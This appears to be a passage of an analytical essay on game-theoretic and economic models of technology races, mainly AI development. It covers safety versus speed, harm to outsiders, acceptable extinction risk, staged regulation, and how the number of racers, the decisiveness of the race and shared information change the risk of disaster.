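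More racers also make unsafe development look better in a long race, though the reason is less convincing. The income per step is fixed, so each developer gets a smaller share but still pays the full cost of safety. With an income of 6, a safety cost of 1 and no detection, all-unsafe development pays better than all-safe development up to a risk of 0.33 for two developers and 0.83 for five. If the developers' combined safety costs exceed the income, they lose money at every step when they are all safe. It might then be better to reduce the number of companies than to reduce safety.

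Han and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold when a setback caused by an unsafe developer makes its safe rival lose part or all of its earnings too. Neither threshold for short races changes, because the safe rival would have missed the prize anyway and had only its small income from each step to lose.

The test is weaker than it seems, because two unsafe developers still do not harm each other. Suppose instead that a setback at either one destroys the payoffs of both, as in the two-firm game described earlier. Each then keeps its winnings with probability (1 − p_r)². For s = 1.5, the lower threshold, where the dilemma zone starts, falls from 0.33 to 0.18, while the upper threshold falls only from 0.78 to 0.71.

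In the long race, sharing the setback makes unsafe behaviour spread further, because safe developers suffer for risks they did not take. Han and colleagues count this spread as an improvement in welfare and a reason for less regulation, since developers earn more in those conditions if all are unsafe. This odd result follows from judging every outcome by what developers earn.

### Counting harm to outsiders

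"Social welfare" in the model is the developers' average payoff, which leaves out customers, neighbours and everyone else outside the race. When Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the model into a game for human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they likewise made the loss from a setback fall only on the player who had it.

A simple extension, which is not in Han and colleagues' paper, shows how much the omission matters in a short race. Let a developer's payoff per step be 1 if all are safe, and let each setback cost outsiders L on the same scale. An unsafe developer among unsafe rivals then earns (1 − p_r)s on average and does p_r × L of harm to outsiders. Safety is better for developers and outsiders together when 1 exceeds (1 − p_r)s − p_r × L, which gives

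p_r > (s − 1)/(s + L).

| Harm to outsiders (L) | Lower threshold for s = 1.5 | Race needs regulating when p_r is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 to 0.78 |

When L is 0, the formula gives the original threshold of 1 − 1/s. The upper threshold stays at 0.78 whatever the value of L, because harm to outsiders does not change the behaviour of developers who ignore it. The range of risks that call for regulation therefore expands only into the innovation zone. A race with a setback risk of 0.2 was a clear case for leaving developers alone, but it becomes a case for regulation once outsiders lose more than a safe developer earns.

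The size of L depends on the technology. Faulty ad-placement software may ruin its maker but hardly affect anyone else, while a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory can do damage worth far more than the laboratory could have earned.

The model also leaves out the benefits a technology can bring to outsiders. Suppose the public gains four times as much as the developers, and a setback destroys this benefit along with the developers' earnings. With L at 4, the lower threshold is then 0.22 instead of 0.09. No public benefit, however large, can raise the threshold above the original 0.33, because speed multiplies the benefit by the same 1.5 as the developers' earnings and a setback destroys both with the same probability.

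### What is an earlier finish worth?

The lower threshold also depends on Han and colleagues' choice to divide a developer's winnings by the number of steps taken to get them. Winning the same prize in two thirds of the time therefore counts as earning 50% more. This makes sense if the winner can immediately start another equally valuable race, but if the prize comes only once, finishing early brings it sooner without making it larger.

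Suppose safe development takes 27 months and unsafe development takes 18, again a speed gain of 1.5. At Gan's discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, getting the prize nine months sooner makes it about 2.3 percent more valuable, compared with 50 percent under the original method. All-safe development is then the better outcome once the setback risk exceeds about 2 percent, even if nobody outside the race is harmed. The upper threshold also falls, from 78 to about 67 percent, so the dilemma zone for two developers runs from roughly 2 to 67 percent.

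Neither method suits every technology. A drug that would save thousands of lives a month loses far more than 0.25 percent of its value with each month of delay, because the patients who die waiting never benefit from it. For a product that people would just like to have a little earlier, the original method greatly overestimates the value of speed. The claim that regulation does harm in the innovation zone is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of what speed is worth.

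### Over-regulation outside the model

Regulation can go too far, but high compliance costs alone do not prove that it has. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis to limit risk-taking by large banks. The paper puts the added cost to banks at more than 50 billion dollars a year, and notes that 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines. Whether the law went too far also depends on how many bank failures it prevented and what those would have cost. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* treats the act as poorly designed, but finds little support for the claim that any safety oversight makes an industry less competitive.

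Rules can sometimes block safety improvements. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) gives the example of American freight railways, where automated track inspection could make trains both safer and more efficient but faces regulatory barriers. This case lacks the trade-off between safety and speed that the race models depend on, so removing the barriers would improve both.

How strict a rule is can matter as much as whether there is one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider of an AI model and the firms that build products on it, all of which can invest in safety. Requiring a minimum level of safety does not reduce their investment, and under some conditions a moderate minimum benefits both the industry and its customers. But a minimum that is too strict may drive the provider out of the market. Han and colleagues' model cannot show these effects, because its developers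 are either safe or unsafe at each step and never leave the race.

Regulation can also reduce the number of racers by burdening small companies more than large ones. Han (2022) raises this worry about AI in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*. In the short-race model, fewer racers would shrink the dilemma zone, so losing small companies would do some good as well as harm. The model omits what customers lose when a few large companies dominate a market.

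The same paper shows that penalising every unsafe developer, regardless of zone, reduces unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, where it is harmful, but also in the innovation zone, where it is beneficial.

### Finding the zone of a real race

To use the thresholds, a regulator needs to know the setback risk and how much time developers save by cutting corners. Small errors in either can reverse the advice. The table gives the two thresholds for a short race between two developers, assuming no harm to outsiders.

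| Speed of unsafe development (s) | Regulation harmful below | Regulation redundant above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

At a setback risk of 0.3, a race needs regulating if unsafe developers are 1.4 times as fast as safe ones, but not if they are 1.5 times as fast. A regulator probably could not measure the speed gain that precisely, especially since the developers who know it best would prefer not to be regulated.

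Nobody has estimated these quantities for a real race. The speed gain of 1.5 and the prize of 10,000 are illustrations. Han (2023) acknowledges in *Evolutionary game theory* that regulators usually lack data on the risks and gains of cutting corners while a technology is at an early stage, and later models have not supplied those data. For s = 1.5, a two-company race would be in the dilemma zone at Gan's higher risk figure, 75 percent, and in the innovation zone at the lower, 25 percent. The comparison is loose, because Gan's figures describe a catastrophe for the whole industry rather than a setback for one developer, but the risk is far too uncertain to tell which zone a real race is in.

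Deciding whether a race is short or long is no easier. Han described AI that can do anything a human can as a distant goal and self-driving cars safer than the average driver as a near one. But the equations depend on how the prize compares with the income along the way, and the time needed to reach the goal is a poor guide to that. A race to develop a drug is short if the drug earns nothing until its approval, even if development takes ten years. Two software companies that will reach their goal next year may be in a long race if their sales already bring in a comfortable income. AI companies sell their current systems while they pursue a much larger reward, so the short-race and long-race parts of the model may both apply to them at once.

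A real race may also differ from the model. An accident or scandal could destroy public trust and lengthen the race for everyone, including the unsafe developer. Han and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that a goal such as human-level AI may require winning several races of different lengths. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such models, objects that most of them assume the winner takes everything and ignore the social setting in which developers work. For example, companies that test each other's systems or share safety standards may not behave like companies that only compete. If the slower developer keeps a substantial part of the prize, the safe strategy does better against unsafe rivals and the dilemma zone ends at a lower level of risk.

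A regulator that cannot identify the zone has to consider how bad each mistake would be. With a speed gain of 1.5, enforcing safety when the risk is 0.2 reduces the developers' payoffs from 60 to 50, while failing to enforce it when the risk is 0.6 leaves them with 30 instead of 50. Failing to regulate is the worse mistake here, even without counting harm to outsiders. But if unsafe development were four times as fast, enforcing safety when the risk is 0.2 would reduce payoffs from 160 to 50.

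## How much risk is a large gain worth, and how can a regulator decide before the risk is known?

Suppose an investor can put 1 into a new technology. It has a 0.9 probability of working and returning 20, and a 0.1 probability of causing a disaster that costs the public 500.

| | It works (0.9) | Disaster (0.1) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | +19 | −1 | +17 |
| Society | +19 | −501 | −33 |

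Society's row includes the investor's gain, so the disaster accounts for the whole difference between society's result and the investor's. Because the investor can lose only its stake, the project is an excellent investment for it even though the public has an expected loss of 50.

Limited liability is the main legal reason for this difference. Under this rule, shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. If a company owes its victims 500 and owns 1, the victims collect 1 and the shareholders do not have to pay the rest. The rule is useful because people can buy shares in a company they cannot supervise, such as a railway, without risking everything they own. But once the stake is gone, a worse disaster costs the investor nothing more, so the investor would still expect 17 even if the public stood to lose 5 million.

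With these payoffs, the investor expects to profit from the project at any disaster probability below 95 percent, while society should refuse it above about 3.7 percent. The investor would refuse at a probability of 10 percent only if a disaster cost it 170 on top of its stake. Liability law and insurance can shift some of the loss back to the company, but a court cannot collect 170 from a company worth 30.

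Society's total may also include gains that the investor never receives. If the technology is a drug that would give patients better health worth another 40, their expected benefit is 36, and society's result rises from −33 to +3. A regulator who compared only the company's profit with the damage would wrongly block the drug.

### Trading growth against the risk of extinction

Weighing gains and losses in money works badly when a disaster could kill everyone, because no payment could make up for it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023; journal version 2024) asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept for faster economic growth.

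In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, and each year of growth carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Jones says he made up the risk figure for illustration. Society has to decide when to stop. Another year is worth the risk as long as

growth rate ≥ yearly risk × value of a year of life,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. For the average American it is about 6, from roughly $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 of consumption. The first year therefore costs 1 percent of 6, or 6 percent of a year's consumption, and brings 10 percent. As people grow richer, they value a year of life more highly compared with further consumption. They should stop when the multiple reaches 10.

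How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Economists measure this with a number called gamma (γ). When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

| γ | Years of fast growth | Consumption multiplied by | Accepted risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
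| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With γ at 1, the value of a year of life rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before the multiple reaches 10, compared with 57 percent when γ is 2. Jones (2025) explains the difference in a set of slides: people do not need a fourth flat-screen television, but they do want more years to enjoy a comfortable life. The cutoff in the slides is 2 percent or less for both higher values of γ.

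The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the expected loss in the first year is equivalent to 12 percent of consumption and the gain is 10 percent, so society should not start at all, even with γ at 1.

In a second model, society faces the whole risk at once, when it adopts the technology. For 10 percent growth, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent if γ is 2, and 1.9 percent if γ is 3. Even unlimited consumption raises these figures only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent, because consumption can add only a limited amount to a person's well-being when γ is above 1. Longer lives have a much larger effect, because a lower risk of dying of cancer, for example, can offset a higher risk of dying in an AI disaster. If AI also halved the yearly death rate, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the acceptable risk would rise to 29 percent for γ of 2 and 26.5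 percent for γ of 3.

That last result supports moving quickly, but it has two weaknesses. First, it treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and accounting for this would lower the cutoffs. Second, it compares adopting the technology now with never adopting it. If a few years of safety work would deliver the same cures at a lower risk, adopting now should be compared with waiting, and Jones accepts that delay may then be best.

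People would also disagree about the right cutoff even if they agreed on the danger. Under the first model's formula, with γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 1 percent, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a total risk of about 11 percent, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept none. Extinction would kill both, so the same decision has to apply to everyone.

A regulator can also pay to reduce the danger. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from how much people already give up to avoid ordinary risks of death. Their choices imply that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than annual output per person. Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of national output a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are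 given no weight.

### Adopting slowly in order to learn

In Jones's models, society learns nothing by waiting, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a danger that society learns about over time. Each sector of their economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may have a disastrous flaw. In their numerical example, the probability of a flaw starts at 20 percent, and a flaw takes 20 years on average to become apparent. When it does, half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back.

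Every quiet year makes a flaw less likely. After t years without a disaster, its probability is

0.2e^(−t/20) / (0.2e^(−t/20) + 0.8),

which falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. The best plan is therefore to start with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and add the others as confidence grows. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up later. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, it takes almost 60.

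In this example, a more productive technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows in proportion to the technology's power, so a faster-growing technology can do more harm later. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. The result holds only when the damage in a sector would exceed what the sector produces with the new technology, and even then faster growth may justify faster adoption in the early years. When the damage is smaller, faster growth justifies faster adoption throughout.

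The result also depends heavily on how long the damage lasts. Suppose a sector's new technology initially produces 1.2 a year, its old one produces 1, and a disaster would do damage worth twice the new technology's output. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the sector should wait about 18 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and about 35 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. But the formula assumes that a sector unable to switch back suffers the damage forever. If the sector could escape the damage after 20 years, it could adopt the technology almost at once in both cases. A regulator may therefore gain more from making a technology easier to withdraw than from delaying it.

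Firms adopt too early in this model because they count only the damage they suffer themselves. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. Taxing every sector at the same rate would slow adoption in all of them, but the firms with the least to lose would still adopt first.

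Restrictions that differ by sector can change the order in which sectors adopt a technology. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with low potential damage choose freely and the rest must wait until a set date. In their model, some version of this policy is always better than no regulation, and adding a uniform tax improves it further. The regulator needs at least a rough idea of which sectors could suffer the most damage. The European Union's AI Act relies on similar judgements when it sets stricter duties for uses such as critical infrastructure.

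The model assumes that a flaw is equally likely to become apparent each year, however powerful the technology has become and however many sectors use it. This makes years without problems seem more reassuring than they should. If the danger appears only at a high level of capability, safe experience with weaker versions reveals little about stronger ones.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the precautionary principle

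Early in a technology's life, a regulator can easily change its course but does not know what harm it will do. Later the harm is visible, but the technology is harder to change because factories, jobs and habits depend on it. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Han and colleagues cite it in support of using a model.

Evidence of benefits may also arrive before evidence of harm. Joshua Gans (2024) observes that this has happened with AI, whose possible harms remain uncertain. A regulator who counted only proven effects would then overlook those possible harms when weighing the benefits.

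The dilemma applies to every new technology, so a regulator cannot use it to decide when to act. One official could use it to defend an early ban and another to defend waiting. It also suggests that knowledge and control depend only on time, although both depend on what people do. Manufacturers began selling CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, in the 1930s. Chemists warned of the danger in 1974, and governments agreed to cut production in 1987. Control was still possible after half a century of use, partly because manufacturers could develop substitutes. Earlier research into the gases' effects on the atmosphere might have brought the warning forward by decades.

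The precautionary principle favours acting early. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stronger version requires developers to prove that a technology is safe before they use it. The case for the principle is strongest when the possible loss is permanent and far larger than the gain.

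The strongest objection to the precautionary principle is that refusing a technology can also cause serious harm. If a drug might save thousands of lives or might have a fatal side effect, a rule against taking any grave risk forbids both approving and rejecting it. The Rio Declaration's version avoids this contradiction by requiring measures to be cost-effective, but the regulator must still work out how much protection is worth its cost, which is the calculation the principle seemed to avoid.

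"Permissionless innovation" is the opposite extreme. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, associate this position with libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer, who would limit the government's role in AI to enforcing existing law and encouraging voluntary standards. This can work well for harms that a company can pay for afterwards, but it offers little protection against a loss of 500 caused by a company with assets of 1.

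### Staged permission

A regulator can let a technology grow in steps, rather than ban it or leave it unrestricted, and use what it learns from each step to decide on the next. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes a theoretical case for this approach. It distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from using a technology on a larger scale, from learning by waiting, which comes from the passage of time. Learning by doing may spread an irreversible danger, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

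One proposed rule is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a developer may expand the technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in and lets the developer choose its own pace below it. In the model, the developer is more eager to expand than the public is, because it bears less of the harm or takes more of the gain. So if it chooses to stay below the cap, it has a strong reason for caution, and the public benefits from that caution too.

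Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule guarantees the public a better minimum outcome than theirs when the regulator does not know what the developer has learned or exactly what it wants. Among the rules that match this guarantee, theirs is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace halfway through. The proof covers a developer without rivals. In a race, a developer that gets bad news may continue to the cap for fear of being overtaken, so a regulator can rely less on its caution.

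Because the danger itself is often hard to measure, a regulator applying such a rule needs observable events that tighten or loosen the limit, such as a failed test or a certain number of users. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares a cap on the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe with rules on how companies divide their computing power. Outside assessors must estimate the risk to enforce the cap, whereas inspectors enforcing the other rules mostly need to know what the chips are being used for. But if safety research proves less effective than expected, a fixed division of computing power keeps development on schedule and lets the danger rise, while a cap on risk delays development.

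The first steps should be reversible. A company can close a trial at one hospital within a day, but it cannot recall software that thousands of people have copied. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that even ordinary use may be hard to reverse, for example if schools have built their teaching around chatbots that turn out to harm learning.

A staged rule also needs review dates and an advance decision about what happens if the evidence is still missing by then. Without that decision, a temporary limit can stay in force long after the reason for it has gone, or a trial can grow into general use without anyone approving it.

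In clinical trials, staging produces the missing information about risk. A company usually gives a new drug first to between 20 and 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose. It then tries the drug on up to several hundred patients to see whether it works, and finally on several hundred to several thousand. Each larger group takes the drug only after results from the previous group have shown that the more common dangers are unlikely. The table gives the chance that a trial includes at least one person who suffers a given side effect.

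| People taking the drug | Side effect strikes 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | over 99% | 39% | 5% |
| 300 | over 99% | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% |

A drug that harms one person in ten would harm 100,000 people if a million took it at once. A first trial of 50 people would almost certainly reveal the problem after harming about five. Even the largest trial in the table would probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, so companies must keep reporting side effects after a drug goes on sale.

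The pause between steps matters as much as their size. In a London trial in 2006, doctors gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men within about an hour and a half. All six became critically ill but survived. If the doctors had waited a day after the first dose, they would probably have harmed only one man. European regulators later advised researchers to leave time between the first volunteers in such trials.

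The method works because a side effect harms one patient at a time and the trial can stop. When a single failure could be catastrophic, a regulator cannot wait to count failures and has to use an earlier warning as the trigger, such as a laboratory leak that happened to infect nobody.

A good early record can also mislead. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature because, by the time of their writing in June 2026, later systems had done no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. That record is weaker evidence about more capable systems than about those already built.

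### Why a race makes waiting costly

Suppose a year of testing would reveal for certain whether the investor's technology would cause the disaster. Society would have to refuse the project without the test, but with it could go ahead in the nine cases out of ten where the technology is safe, for an average gain of 17.1. The investor's expected profit would rise only from 17 to 17.1, because the investor would save only its stake of 1 if the test showed the technology to be unsafe. If a rival has more than a 0.6 percent chance of taking the prize during the year, the investor does better to skip the test.

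Economists call the freedom to postpone an irreversible investment a real option. In the standard theory, greater uncertainty makes this freedom more valuable, so investors should wait longer. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that the United States and China are instead increasing their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Tan's explanation is again that a rival may move first.

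Drug companies race each other too, but none can win by skipping the final trial, because they can't sell a drug without approval. That requirement applies only within the regulator's country, so a regulator who makes domestic companies wait has to consider how long foreign rivals will take to catch up.

Gan turns this into a calculation for AI. In his example, the regulator wants to keep risk at or below about 1 percent a month, without making any stage of development arrive more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit is based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The regulator has to set the rules before learning how much a month of safety research reduces risk.

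Without protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the danger about 5.8 times. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months in the central case and the work takes about 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the deadline allows 30 months. If safety research is only half as productive, the work takes about 34 months and the regulator must break one of the promises. To keep them, safety research must be at least 57 percent as productive as in the central case, and somewhat more in practice because the company also needs computing power to develop the system.

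In Gan's solution, the company does only safety research at first, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Because computing power keeps doubling in the model, a company that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves more for safety. The plan fulfills both promises if productivity is at least about 69 percent of the central figure. At that level, it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent. Customers lose all the value of the service for the first two years, but only 13 percent of its value over five years.

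With better evidence, the same promises could be kept at a smaller loss to customers. If the regulator knew that the productivity of safety research matched the central figure, the company could start development after 7.5 months of that research, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value instead of 13 percent. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so these figures too are only a scenario.

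## Which races are the most dangerous?

Game theorists have modelled how the danger of a race depends on how many developers are racing, how much a small lead is worth, what the developers know about each other and who competes with whom. A regulator can often see these features, though it usually cannot measure the probability of a disaster.

### The number of racers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

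Suppose one team has a capability of 1.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.9, while its rival has a capability of 0.9 and chooses 0.4. Their scores are 0.3 and 0.5, so the weaker team wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

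In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 divided by the maximum capability, however many rivals it has. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With two teams that is half of all cases, and with five it is only a fifth. More rivals therefore reduce the cost of cutting corners and leave the gain unchanged. In equilibrium, every team chooses

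safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent.

Adding teams lowers the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Weak teams take risks but strong ones have less need to, and extra teams make it more likely that a strong team will win safely. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent. If the maximum capability is only 2, the same change raises the risk from 19 to 44 percent.

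In Gan's model, companies use 11 percent of their computing power for capability research when there are two of them, 50 percent when there are three, and 95 percent, the most the model allows, when there are four or five. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. As the number of companies grows, each one takes a smaller share of the danger into account and has more rivals to take the prize from.

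Those figures assume that an extra company adds no danger, so five companies at a given speed are as dangerous as two. Gan chose this assumption to isolate the change in incentives. If each company brings its own hazard, the incentive to hurry no longer rises steadily with the number of companies. By Gan's formula, with two companies, each accepts a month's delay only if it removes at least 7.5 percent of the hazard. This threshold rises to 8.3 percent with three companies, then falls to 8.0 percent with four and 7.5 percent with five. In the cases Gan calculated, the total risk still rises with every added company, because there are more places where a disaster can start.

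Gan also assumes that every new firm brings its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms in an industry. Splitting the pool among more firms still increases the danger, because each firm moves resources from safety to speed. The technology then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

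Their model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of winning is negative. Suppose winning is worth 100 if there is no disaster, a disaster costs each firm 500, and the risk of disaster is 10 percent with two firms and 30 percent with six. The expected value of winning is then 40 with two firms and −80 with six. Each of the six firms would prefer that nobody reached the goal. But if a rival reaches it, a firm faces the same 30 percent risk without the prize and expects to lose 150, so it keeps racing. The number of rivals thus creates what Tan calls a "suicide region".

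Such a firm has a selfish reason to ask for a rule that binds all its rivals, as Bueno de Mesquita points out in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where he is dean. Its calls for regulation may therefore be sincere even as it invests heavily in going faster.

The critical number matters for policies that limit computing power or other inputs. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make the technology safer when there are few firms, since firms can spend more on both safety and speed. In a crowded race, extra resources make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded industry but increase it in a concentrated one.

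Polborn, the third author, had reached a different conclusion a year earlier, with a model in which two players are more reckless than three or more. This is because a small advantage is less likely to change the winner when there are many players. When N players are level, the benefit of a slight edge is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. The harm a player suffers in a catastrophe does not shrink in the same way. The result depends on the players fearing catastrophe more than they want to win. If the most eager player wants to win more than it fears catastrophe, three players can be more reckless than two under Polborn's equilibrium condition.

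The two kinds of model suit different dangers. In Polborn's model, all the racers face the same unknown limit, so a new racer adds no danger unless it goes further than the others. This fits the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which was possible either for every bomb project or for none. It does not fit laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, because each laboratory can have its own leak, so more racers probably mean more risk there. The models give a regulator more reason to expect a benefit from going from two racers to one than from three to two, since a lone developer has nobody to beat.

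### How much a small lead is worth

A race is decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Armstrong and colleagues assumed the extreme case, in which the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model by adding luck. They consider two states that each choose a level of safety, and give a state a chance of winning of

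1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is its score minus its rival's, and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6 and 98 percent if m is 20.

The more decisive a race is, the more states gain by cutting corners on safety. For two states that know they are exactly even, solving these equations gives a safety level of 2/(m × enmity), again capped at 1. The table shows this safety level for an enmity of 0.9.

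| Decisiveness (m) | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 6 | 0.37 | 63% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 89% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states do not know their rival's capability, greater decisiveness always raises the risk, unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is more dangerous than one settled by luck. In their simulations with public capabilities, the risk rises sharply with decisiveness, then falls slightly once the decisiveness parameter, m, passes 20.

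Making the contest more decisive also raises the danger in Gan's, Polborn's and Qi's models. Doubling the decisiveness in Gan's model raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent, and the chance would probably rise further if the companies were not already spending as much on research as the model allows.

The danger also grows if the loser can cause a disaster. In the basic version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, only the winner uses the technology. In an extension, the loser runs risky tests too, and each state bears the consequences of the other's carelessness. Each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less cautious. If the winner's and loser's safety count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, the chosen safety level is 45 percent lower than in the basic version, according to the model's formula.

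A regulator cannot observe m directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that m is low when nobody knows which line of research will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear. Their main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending on the project reached 0.4 percent of national output in 1944, and the government went ahead with the first test even though some physicists feared it might ignite the atmosphere.

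This history fits the model but is weak evidence for it. The war intensified over the same years, so enmity rose along with decisiveness. Publishing research is also different from working safely, and in this case it showed potential enemies how to proceed. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany's surrender had ended the race with Germany.

### What the racers know about each other

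Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information makes a race more dangerous. The table gives the risk of disaster from their formulas.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

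In every row, the race is safest when teams do not know their own capabilities. A team has good reason to take risks if it knows it is weak, but without that knowledge it cannot tell whether it needs to. Total ignorance is hardly a practical policy, because developers learn about their own abilities as they work. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI teams in 2013 were close to total ignorance, because none of them knew how hard the problem was.

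A regulator is more likely to decide whether developers should know *each other's* capabilities. Under the formulas, publishing every team's capability raises the risk in the first row but lowers it in the third, where the teams are less hostile and their capabilities differ less.

When capabilities are public, close races are the most dangerous. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity, just low enough to discourage its rival from overtaking it. If enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster, while a leader that is 1 ahead can be completely safe and still win. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from a weak team winning, which happens only if all the other teams are weak too.

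Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge, except in highly decisive races. In their example, with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer when decisiveness (m) is below 6, and private knowledge is safer above that. This is because luck matters more as m falls. A state that cuts safety by 0.01 against an evenly matched rival raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points if m is 20, but by only half a point if m is 2. Rivals who know they are close therefore quickly stop cutting corners as m falls. States that know only their own capability become safer more slowly, because a weak one still fears that it is far behind.

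The two papers disagree mainly because Armstrong and colleagues left luck out of their model. The highest score always wins their race, which makes it as decisive as possible, and public knowledge of capabilities compares worst with private knowledge in such races. Even then, the difference in risk can be tiny. For the maximum capability and enmity in Emery-Xu and colleagues' example, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 percent in both cases.

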